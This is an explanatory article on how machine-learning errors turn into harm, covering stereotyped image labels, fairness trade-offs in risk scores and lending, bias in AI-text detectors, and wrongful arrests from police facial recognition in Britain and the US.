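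Google has since added a search tool based on its Gemini models. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* still calls the tool experimental. In 2026 users complained that it had trouble finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo, according to ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*. The cause could be the old block or just a bad search tool, and nobody seems to have published a test that would show which.

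### Which labels do people see as stereotypes?

Almost everyone agrees that the gorilla label is among the worst errors a photo app can make. For most labels, developers have no such agreement to guide them, and researchers have often relied on their own intuition. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked the public instead, in four studies of gender stereotypes in photo search.

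The researchers first asked 80 Americans, half of them women, to mark the 80 object labels in COCO, a widely used image dataset, as stereotypically associated with men, with women or with neither. About 20 people judged each object. For 13 objects, a majority marked a stereotype, including handbags and wine glasses for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody marked a stereotype for 18 others, including the keyboard, which earlier researchers had cited as a male stereotype. Another 120 people sorted the 600 labels of a larger dataset, OpenImages, and a majority saw a stereotype in 249.

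When participants in the second study gave their reasons, some said that an association described what they saw around them ("women are often seen wearing handbags"), and others tied it to a role such as cooking. Among those who thought a stereotype was harmful, the most common reason, at 40%, was that it excluded somebody, for example by making people look down on a man who cooks. So even people who agree that "oven" is a stereotype about women may disagree about whom it hurts.

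### Hurt feelings and unchanged minds

Wang and colleagues then distinguished two kinds of harm. Pragmatic harm is a change in what people believe about a group, how they feel towards it or how they treat it. Experiential harm is the bad feeling an error causes in the person who sees it. Chien and Danks had already argued for a broader definition of representational harm in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024).

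To test for pragmatic harm, the team randomly assigned 600 people to one of three versions of a search page and asked them to imagine it was their own phone album. Each page showed five correct pictures and three wrong ones, which were real errors by an image model. In the stereotype-reinforcing version, a search for "oven" wrongly returned three pictures of women. In the stereotype-violating version, the three wrong pictures showed men. The neutral version used the same pictures as the reinforcing one but changed the search word to "bowl", which was possible because all five correct pictures contained both an oven and a bowl. Half the participants saw a second set, based on hair dryers and toothbrushes.

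Participants described the page, then tagged and captioned new pictures. Tagging was a realistic behaviour to measure because online workers like these often label the data used to train the next model. After looking at the page again, participants answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found none of the differences they had predicted.

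Experiential harm was easier to find. In one study, 100 people rated how personally harmful each kind of error was, from 0 to 9. In another, 300 people rated errors on 60 OpenImages labels by how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt. The table gives the differences in points on that scale, and a positive number means the reinforcing error was rated worse.

| Comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
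|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing against neutral, 100 people | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing against violating, 100 people | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Reinforcing against neutral, 300 people | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcing against violating, 300 people | About 0 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women minded reinforcing errors most, by up to about one point out of nine. In the larger study, men minded violating errors more. The researchers attributed much of this to wearable objects such as lipstick, which shifted ratings towards the violating error by 0.94 points among men and 0.69 among women, compared with other objects. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

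These ratings may overstate what an ordinary user feels. Participants saw the errors side by side and had to rate how harmful each was, while someone looking for a picture of her oven may never notice a pattern. But the pictures showed strangers, and a wrong label on a user's own face could hurt more.

### What can one search page say about years of use?

The null result on beliefs rules out only a large, immediate effect. With 200 people per version, a comparison of two versions has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and a smaller chance after correcting for multiple tests. Earlier experiments suggest that the real effects are modest. In one by Kay and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, biased search results accounted for 7% of a person's opinion about how many women work in an occupation. An effect too small for this design to detect from a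 single page could still matter over thousands of pages.

They could also add very little, because adults have heard the stereotype linking women with ovens all their lives, and one more source may barely change their beliefs even over a decade. Another team had more success with jobs that few people can picture, such as peruker (wigmaker). Wang and colleagues suspect that pragmatic harm is diffuse and slow, and recommend long-term observational studies. In such studies, it would be hard to separate a photo app's influence from that of television, family and everything else.

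Two newer experiments leave open whether repeated errors change what people think of women, because neither measured it. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that telling people a statement might come from AI had no significant overall effect on how much they agreed with it. In *GLEaN* (2026), people trusted AI less after learning about bias in an image generator. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a long-term version of the search-page study.

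### Should felt harm decide what to fix first?

In an earlier draft, *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (2023), Wang, Bai and colleagues concluded that harm alone isn't enough to determine which errors deserve priority. The 2025 version still argues that designers should give less weight to men's discomfort with the label "lipstick" on a man if that discomfort comes from transphobia or a fear of seeming unmanly.

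The studies did not test that condition, because they recorded how bad people felt about an error but not why. Fear for one's own manhood also can't explain why women's ratings shifted in the same direction. A man might also dislike the label because his friends will tease him, and a trans man because it misgenders him. Discounting all men's answers would discount those reasons too.

The researchers also acknowledge a tension in taking women's reports at face value while setting aside some of men's. One possible way to resolve it is to consider what the person complaining assumes. A woman who objects to "oven" may be objecting to being treated as a housewife. A man who objects to "lipstick" because it likens him to a woman is assuming that the comparison demeans him. This is a moral reason to weigh the two complaints differently, and someone who thinks all distress counts equally will not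 accept it.

The more modest claim that felt harm is not enough does not depend on any theory of men's motives. A score for how much an error hurts leaves out how often the error happens and how fixing it affects other errors. If developers make a model less likely to detect ovens beside women, it may detect more of them beside men.

Automatic measures of bias can't yet replace asking people. A common one, bias amplification, measures how much a model exaggerates correlations in its data. In COCO, one version of it associates ovens and wine glasses with men, whereas participants reported the opposite stereotype, so a developer who reduced it could make the model falsely detect more ovens beside women. On OpenImages, Wang and colleagues found that two such measures identified only about half of the 249 stereotyped objects, compared with 42% for a random pick. They matched the gender in the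 stereotype 57% and 61% of the time.

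## When does a gap in error rates between groups become a gap in harm?

Auditors who check a classifier for unfairness usually compare its error rates across groups. An error-rate gap is a useful warning, but the harm that false alarms do to a group also depends on how often its innocent members go through the classifier and what each false alarm costs them:

harm to a group = exposure × error rate × consequence

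This is the false-alarm half of the expected-harm formula, worked out for one group at a time.

Suppose the north and south of a city each have 100,000 people, and a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% for both groups. Inspectors run 10,000 checks a year in the north and 40,000 in the south, and everyone they check is innocent. The north gets 100 wrongful flags and the south gets 400. Southerners face four times the risk at the same error rate because somebody decided to check the south more often. Police make a similar decision when they choose whose faces to scan. The harm from each flag can differ too. A week-long freeze on a bank account annoys a family with savings, but may cause a family without savings to miss the rent.

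Exposure also matters in university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely flagged an essay as AI-written, but the false positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several. With an illustrative false positive rate of 0.5% per essay and independent errors, an applicant's chance of at least one false flag rises from 0.5% with one essay to 3.9% with eight. If scholarship applicants have to write extra essays, they run a higher risk even when the false positive rate per essay is the same for everyone.

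### Two kinds of equality that conflict

Even the error-rate part of the formula is hard to equalise. The dog classifier had the same error rates for two groups of users but different precision, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this conflict between equal error rates and equal precision is general. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica accurately reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also accurately, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

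To see why, let p be a group's base rate and PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value). The classifier catches a fraction 1 − FNR of the true cases, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so:

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

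FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. The table shows 1,000 people from each of two groups, both with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 50% |
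|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 200 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 400 |
| People who will not reoffend | 800 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Developers can choose which quantity to leave unequal, but if they kept precision at the 59% observed for white defendants and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend.

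The base rates are also doubtful, because many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police clear 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and comparing precision or error rates between groups could mislead.

### Which error hurts?

A developer can't equalise every measure across groups, so the choice of which to equalise should depend on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk rating the minimum. Under this policy, a gap in false positive rates translates directly into a gap in harm. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty differs between two groups by the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the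 maximum and minimum penalties. With the rates in the table and a 12-month gap between the penalties, people in the higher-base-rate group who would not reoffend serve 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in the other group.

Other risk scores help officials decide who gets support. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment, an American federal tool, is meant for this kind of use, so a high-risk rating may benefit the person who receives it. In that case, the people harmed are those who needed help and didn't get it, so an auditor should compare false negative rates. Precision matters most to whoever acts on the rating. A judge who sees a high-risk rating on two files will probably give it the same weight in both, which is a mistake if the rating is right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other.

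One argument against equalising error rates at all is that it can increase total harm. If each type of error does the same harm whoever it affects, Elkan's threshold rule minimises total harm by setting a single cut-off for everybody. When groups differ in risk, a single cut-off usually produces unequal error rates, and equalising them means flagging some low-risk people or sparing some high-risk ones. Defenders of equal false positive rates can reply that an innocent person should not face a higher risk of punishment because of what other members of her group do. This reply seems strong for prison sentences but much weaker for bag searches.

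### How a fairness rule can hurt the people it favours

So far the consequence of a decision has been the same for everyone. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a case where it varies from person to person and being selected can do harm. A bank lends to people whose credit scores are above a threshold. In the simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank needs a higher chance of repayment, 80%, to break even.

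The next table uses invented figures for a small group of 100 applicants and shows only the 40 most likely to repay. The unit of bank profit is what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Expected score change | Expected bank profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | +52.5 | +0.50 |
| 10 | 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 50% | −37.5 | −1.50 |

Without regulation, the bank lends to the top ten of the small group's 100 applicants, and the group's average score rises by about 5.3 points. If it lent to the top twenty, the average would rise by 7.1 points. Suppose a regulator requires equal lending rates, and the bank lends profitably to 40% of a much larger group. The bank would lose more by cutting those loans than by making bad loans to the small group, so it lends to 40 people in the small group too. The small group's average score then falls by about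 0.4 points, which leaves the group worse off than if the bank had lent to none of them.

Liu and colleagues call a fall in a group's average credit score active harm. In their simulation, which used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, requiring equal lending rates across groups lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan. The average did not fall under a rule that required the bank to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither rule caused active harm, because the bank was so cautious that a push to lend more could help. Fairness rules are also more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay.

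The result depends on assumptions about what happens after a decision. The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are modelling choices, and in the model a refusal has no effect on the applicant, which is wrong for someone who needs the loan to repair the car she drives to work. A group's average score can also rise while many of its members go bankrupt. Liu and colleagues propose a more direct alternative, in which the bank accepts a limited loss of profit and makes the loans that raise the group's average score the most. In the example, it would lend to 20 people. This approach needs a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that doesn't require a known formula linking a decision to its later effects, but it still requires observations of those effects.

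### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

AI-text detectors are classifiers that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The best-known evidence of a gap in their error rates comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on two sets of human-written essays: 91 from a Chinese forum for people preparing for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written.

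The essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that their words were easy for a language model to predict. Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose predictable words. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), also describes a test of this explanation. False flags became less common when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and more common when they had it simplify the American essays.

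These figures are out of date, but the gap remains. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. In Czech, they found no consistent gap. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, but among more advanced writers it flagged native speakers more often. Non-native writers of Czech make many grammatical errors, which make their text harder to predict. In the English essays, Plagramme's output barely correlated with how predictable the text was, so the 2023 explanation doesn't seem to account for the remaining gap.

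Comparing Chinese test-takers with American schoolchildren also mixes language background with age, topic and kind of essay. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with a version polished by a human editor. One of the three works for the editing company that supplied the data. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised some detectors' AI scores and lowered others', so style affects the scores even when the author and content stay the same. The data contain no manuscripts by native speakers, so the study can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers.

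Some commercial detectors now wrongly flag very little human writing. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%) and missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field. If the same false-flag rate held for student essays, Pangram would wrongly flag about 20 of every 100,000 human-written ones, or as many as 110 at the top of the confidence interval. An overall rate this low limits how many people a gap between groups can hurt, but the errors could still affect one group more often than another.

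Deciding what counts as a false positive may be the harder problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags are correct at a university that forbids all AI help, but they are false accusations at one that allows students to fix their grammar with AI. There, they will fall more often on students who need that help or who use AI to translate. Two universities could therefore use the same detector on the same essays and find very different gaps in false positive rates between groups.

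*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a widely used AI-writing detector, has said the detector's error rates differ between native and non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. The paper describes the evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers as anecdotal.

### A penalty or a conversation

How much the gap matters depends on what happens to flagged students. Suppose 1,000 honest non-native students and 1,000 honest native students each submit one essay, and the detector has Plagramme's error rates on the English essays. It flags about 231 non-native students and no native ones. If the university automatically fails every flagged essay, 231 innocent students fail. If teachers talk to each flagged student and wrongly uphold 5% of the accusations, about 12 fail and the others lose an afternoon.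 The gap in error rates is the same in both cases, but the gap in wrongful failures is about 20 times as large under the automatic rule. Under the automatic rule, even Plagramme's one-point gap in Czech could cause ten extra failures per 1,000 students, nearly as many as the English gap causes when teachers talk to students first.

The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports the case of a teacher named Hahn, who asked a student flagged by Turnitin's detector for notes and other materials. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted PDFs, and Hahn concluded that the detector was wrong. He later noticed that it flagged international students much more often. Even when these conversations clear them, international students have the burden of defending themselves more often than their classmates, and a student who doesn't keep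 drafts may struggle to do so.

A formal investigation can do serious harm even when it clears the student. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University Wrongly Accused Students of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called these figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals. One nursing student spent six months under investigation with "results withheld" on her transcript. She was applying for graduate jobs when she was accused, Bergin (2025) reported for ABC News.

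NDTV's *Australian University Caught Using AI to Wrongly Accuse Students of Cheating* reports that students had to prove their innocence, and that the university's case depended on a single AI-generated report. Turnitin warns against using its detector as the sole basis for action against a student. The university announced in *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) that it would switch the detector off from 17 March 2025.

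The share of dismissed cases is not an error rate, because some innocent students may have accepted a penalty to end the matter and some guilty ones may have had their cases dismissed. The reports also don't give the number of non-native writers among the accused, so this case shows how serious the consequence can be but not how it was distributed across groups.

A written policy may not determine what happens to a student who is flagged. The University of Melbourne says that a Turnitin report alone is not enough for an allegation, but students and tutors told Farrago, the university's student magazine, that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence. If a university can't rely on its staff to check flags, it should raise the detector's threshold.

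### When every product fails the same person

A wrong decision usually does less harm if the person can go elsewhere. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, illustrate this with three companies and ten excellent job candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two, those two are left without a job. If each rejects a different pair, all ten can find work. Every company has a false negative rate of 20% in both cases, so auditors who examine one company at a time can't distinguish them.

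The researchers define a systemic failure as an input that every available product gets wrong. They looked for such failures in the results of nine commercial systems on 11 datasets of text, images and speech, with three competing systems for each task. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. On all 11 datasets, systemic failures were more common than they would be if errors were independent.

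Competition and technical progress did little to reduce systemic failures, in which every system gets the same input wrong. When one system improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on inputs that both rivals got wrong, although such inputs made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. In one year, Amazon's system for judging the tone of reviews fixed 78 systemic failures on one dataset and created 78 new ones.

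Joint failures can also be more common for one group. In a set of 656 skin images, two diagnostic models failed together on the darkest skin 8.2% more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5% less often. Two dermatologists' mistakes coincided even more often than the models' did, but this tendency did not vary significantly with skin tone.

Systems may fail on the same inputs partly because those inputs are hard. Toups and colleagues found that systemic failures were more common on faces whose expressions human labellers disagreed about, but they also occurred on faces that the labellers found easy. Shared training data may be another cause, but the team couldn't test this because the companies disclose too little. The cause makes no difference to someone whom every voice assistant misunderstands. However, most of the datasets contain separate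 recordings, pictures and reviews and don't track people through a real market, so the study can't show how many people are shut out of one.

The TOEFL essays show the same pattern. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays, or 20%. If their errors were independent, with an average false positive rate of 61%, we would expect all seven to flag at most about 3% of the essays. Switching to another of the seven detectors, or using one for a second opinion, would not help those 18 writers.

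### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A developer can close an error-rate gap by improving results for the group with the worse ones or by worsening results for the other group. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that many fairness methods close the gap at least partly by worsening results, which they call levelling down. Suppose a cancer screening tool catches 90% of cases among women and 80% among men. If its developers adjust it to miss another 10% of the women's cancers, the gap disappears, but no man is better off.

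Developers can make a cancer detection tool worse for one group without intending to. They set the software to equalize two groups' error rates while losing as little overall accuracy as possible, and the best way to do that often includes worsening the better rate. They don't specify how many cancers the tool should catch.

A loss to one group is easier to justify when another group gains from it. If a hospital can afford only a fixed number of scans, giving more to men may mean giving fewer to women, but the men benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. They argue that few theories of justice would support such losses, and that theories that give priority to the worst off or aim for everyone to have enough would not. Someone who values equality for its own sake might still see some good in the equal rates, but would have to explain why that good is worth the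 extra missed cancers.

Their alternative, which they call levelling up, is to set a minimum standard that the tool must meet for every group, such as catching at least 90% of cancers. The developers could meet it by lowering the threshold for men, which would also send more healthy men for biopsies. Better data or a better model might avoid those extra biopsies, but might not be available. Anyone setting a minimum standard therefore still has to compare the harm of missed cancers with the harm of unnecessary biopsies.

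For AI-text detectors, levelling down would mean falsely accusing more native speakers. One of the 13 detectors that Park and colleagues tested flagged every manuscript from before ChatGPT, and a detector that flags everything has no gap in error rates between groups. A university that levelled up would instead set a maximum false positive rate for every group of students and raise the detector's threshold until no group exceeded that rate. More AI-written essays would then go undetected, and some of the harm would fall on honest students who compete for grades with students who cheat.

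## How does a wrong face match become a wrongful arrest?

In February 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, aged 26, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Face recognition software had wrongly matched him to another person of South Asian heritage, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Police procedure puts several people between a match and an arrest, so a bad classifier alone can't cause a mistake like this.

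Police call a search for someone in an existing picture retrospective facial recognition. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official accuracy test describes how the British version works:

1. Probe image: investigators obtain a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media.
2. Gallery: software compares the picture with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, which show people whom police have detained.
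3. Threshold: the software scores each comparison for similarity and discards those that score too low.
4. Candidate list: it returns the faces that remain.
5. Human review: a trained operator looks at those faces and decides whether any of them matches the probe.
6. Further enquiries: the investigating officer checks the match again and looks for other evidence.
7. Arrest, if the evidence supports it.

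The classifier's part ends at step 4. It sorts pairs of pictures into "similar enough" and "not similar enough", and a false positive is a pair showing two different people that it sorts as "similar enough".

### One comparison or 19 million

Unlocking a phone with a face is a different task from a police search, although both compare faces. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes the phone as verifying an identity, because it checks one face against a stored image. Police trying to identify someone check one face against a long list.

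Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons. That is excellent for a phone, because a stranger who picks it up has a one in 10 million chance of getting in. The same error rate gives very different results when the gallery is large. The table includes a live camera that police used at the ferry port of Holyhead, with details from *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a government data release.

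| Use | Images compared with each face | Expected false matches per face |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Live camera at Holyhead, 10–12 November | 1,942 | 0.0002 |
| Search of the national database | About 19 million | 1.9 |

One search of the national database makes 19 million comparisons. If each has a 1 in 10 million chance of a false match, the search should produce 1.9 false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^19,000,000, or about 85%. The Holyhead camera scanned 2,038 faces in three days and raised no alerts. Those scans involved about 4 million comparisons, roughly a fifth as many as one database search.

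Testers therefore use two rates. NIST, the American standards agency, defines the false match rate as the share of pairs of different people that score at or above the threshold. For searches, it uses the false positive identification rate, which is how often the software returns anyone when the person searched for has no picture in the gallery. To keep this rate at 0.04% in a gallery of 19 million, a system could make only about one false match in 47 billion comparisons.

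Two women of the same age and ethnicity are more likely to be falsely matched than two strangers picked at random, but these calculations treat every pair of strangers as equally easy to confuse. A larger gallery also contains more people who look like the person in the probe image, so the false matches that reach the operator are the most convincing ones.

A search can wrongly return a person only if the gallery contains a picture of her. Computer Weekly quotes an official report as saying that police forces still keep and use custody images of people they arrested but never charged, so a single past arrest can create this exposure. British police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software. If each search covered the whole gallery, an error rate of one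 in 10 million comparisons would give every image about a 3% chance per year of appearing in a search for somebody else.

### What did the official test find?

The best public evidence on the British system is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the national database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the test and published the results on 4 December 2025.

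The laboratory measured how often the software found someone whose picture was in the gallery, and how often it returned a face when the right person's picture was not there. It also compared results by race, sex and age. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates for the three racial groups, and CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) gives the rate for Black women.

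| Result | Rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Right person returned, if in the gallery | Over 99% | The setting police use |
| False positives, white people | 0.04% | A lower setting |
| False positives, Asian people | 4.0% | A lower setting |
| False positives, Black people | 5.5% | A lower setting |
| False positives, Black women | 9.9% | A lower setting |

The table does not describe one product with one threshold. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports the racial gap at a "lower accuracy setting". The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software is more likely to return wrong faces for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that officials refused to tell them which threshold was in use, so the public can't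 tell how closely the group rates describe everyday searches.

At the lower setting, 55 of every 1,000 searches for Black people who are not in the gallery would return at least one innocent person, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for white people. The rate for Black women is 9.9%, so the rate for Black men must be below the 5.5% average.

The 99% hit rate is easy to misread because it applies only when the offender has a picture in the gallery. If she has never had a custody photograph taken, every face on the list is wrong. In 1,000 searches with a hit rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5.5%, if 600 of the offenders are in the gallery, the software returns 594 lists that include the offender and 22 that don't, so 96% of the lists contain the offender. If only 100 are in the gallery, it returns 99 lists that include the offender and about 50 that don't, and the share falls to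 67%. Officers could therefore come to trust the software when they search for shoplifters with long records, and then trust it too much when they search for a first-time offender.

Newer software makes fewer of these mistakes. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes large improvements in Cognitec's later versions, including for older West African women, the group with the most errors. But software that performs well overall can still make far more errors for some groups than for others. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the system that performed best in March 2025 made 358 times as many false matches among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Both rates could still be tiny, so we can't tell from the ratio how many people the system would harm.

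### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold. The documents record that this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, and that the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the next month.

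At the higher threshold, 42 out of every 100 searches no longer produced a lead they would have produced before. The laboratory found a false positive rate of 9.9% even for Black women. If the software made mistakes no more often in police work, and the police had not set their threshold lower than the laboratory's, then at most about ten of the 42 lost lists contained only wrong faces, and the other 32 or more included the right person. In that case the forces had good reason to complain. But the software may have done much worse on grainy crime pictures than it did in the laboratory, which would make the lower threshold harder to defend. Following up a sample of the lost leads by hand would show how many were correct, but the police do not seem to have published such a check.

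Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," he told Wilding and Boffey.

Under Elkan's rule, the right threshold depends on what the police do with a wrong match. If an operator always spots the mistake, a false positive wastes only a few minutes of staff time, and a low threshold makes sense for a murder inquiry. If the mistake can lead to an arrest, the threshold should be much higher. Defenders of the low threshold are therefore relying on human review. The Home Office said when it published the test that visual checks by a trained user and an investigating officer reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person.

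The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called the delay "disappointing" because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Leads that officers treat as proof

In response to the test, the Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to check whether the human safeguards worked, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), also a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on potential matches without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers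 relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

The inspectors found problems earlier in the process as well. Users uploaded probe images that were blurred or contained several faces. The gallery included people whose custody pictures forces should have deleted. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The summaries refer only to "some investigators" and don't give a rate or the number of innocent people who came under suspicion. CaraComp reports the inspection's finding that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match, but this is not a success rate because nobody has reported how many of those matches were correct. CaraComp also reports that police did not always log their searches. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November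 2025, but the missing logs make this less reassuring. A suspect who never learns that a face search led officers to her can't complain about it, and an auditor can't trace the search without a log.

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026. Detroit police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An officer who compared Woodruff with the footage, and not just her face with a database picture, could have ruled her out before arresting her.

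Florida police made a similar mistake while investigating an attempt to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach. In 2024, officers arrested a man who lived hundreds of miles away after software used by the Jacksonville sheriff's office rated him a 93% match. Prosecutors later dropped the case. A score like that measures how similar two pictures are, not the chance that the man is guilty. Even if the software were perfectly calibrated on pairs of faces, the score would not give that chance, which also depends on how many similar faces the gallery holds.

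A photo line-up held after a face match adds less evidence than it seems to, because it tests resemblance a second time. In Woodruff's case, police put her picture in a line-up and the victim picked her out. But the software had chosen her because she resembled the person in the probe, so a witness who remembered the offender's face was likely to make the same mistake. Phone records, a receipt or a visible pregnancy can contradict a face match because they don't depend on what the face looks like.

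### What changes when the person is standing there?

Live facial recognition compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science office. When the software raises an alert, an officer checks it and may stop the person.

The watchlists are much smaller than the national gallery. The National Physical Laboratory tested another live system, Corsight Apollo 4, with lists of up to 180,000 entries, less than a hundredth of the size of the national gallery (Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*). Live systems partly offset their smaller lists by scanning a great many faces.

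Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, which led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate, which depends heavily on the denominator. Nine errors in 1.38 million faces is about one in 153,000, but almost none of those faces triggered an alert. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, and there were no other correct alerts, then nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7%. Any correct alerts that didn't lead to an arrest would lower that share. The rate per face matters to people deciding whether to walk past the camera, while an officer deciding how to approach someone the system has flagged needs the rate per alert.

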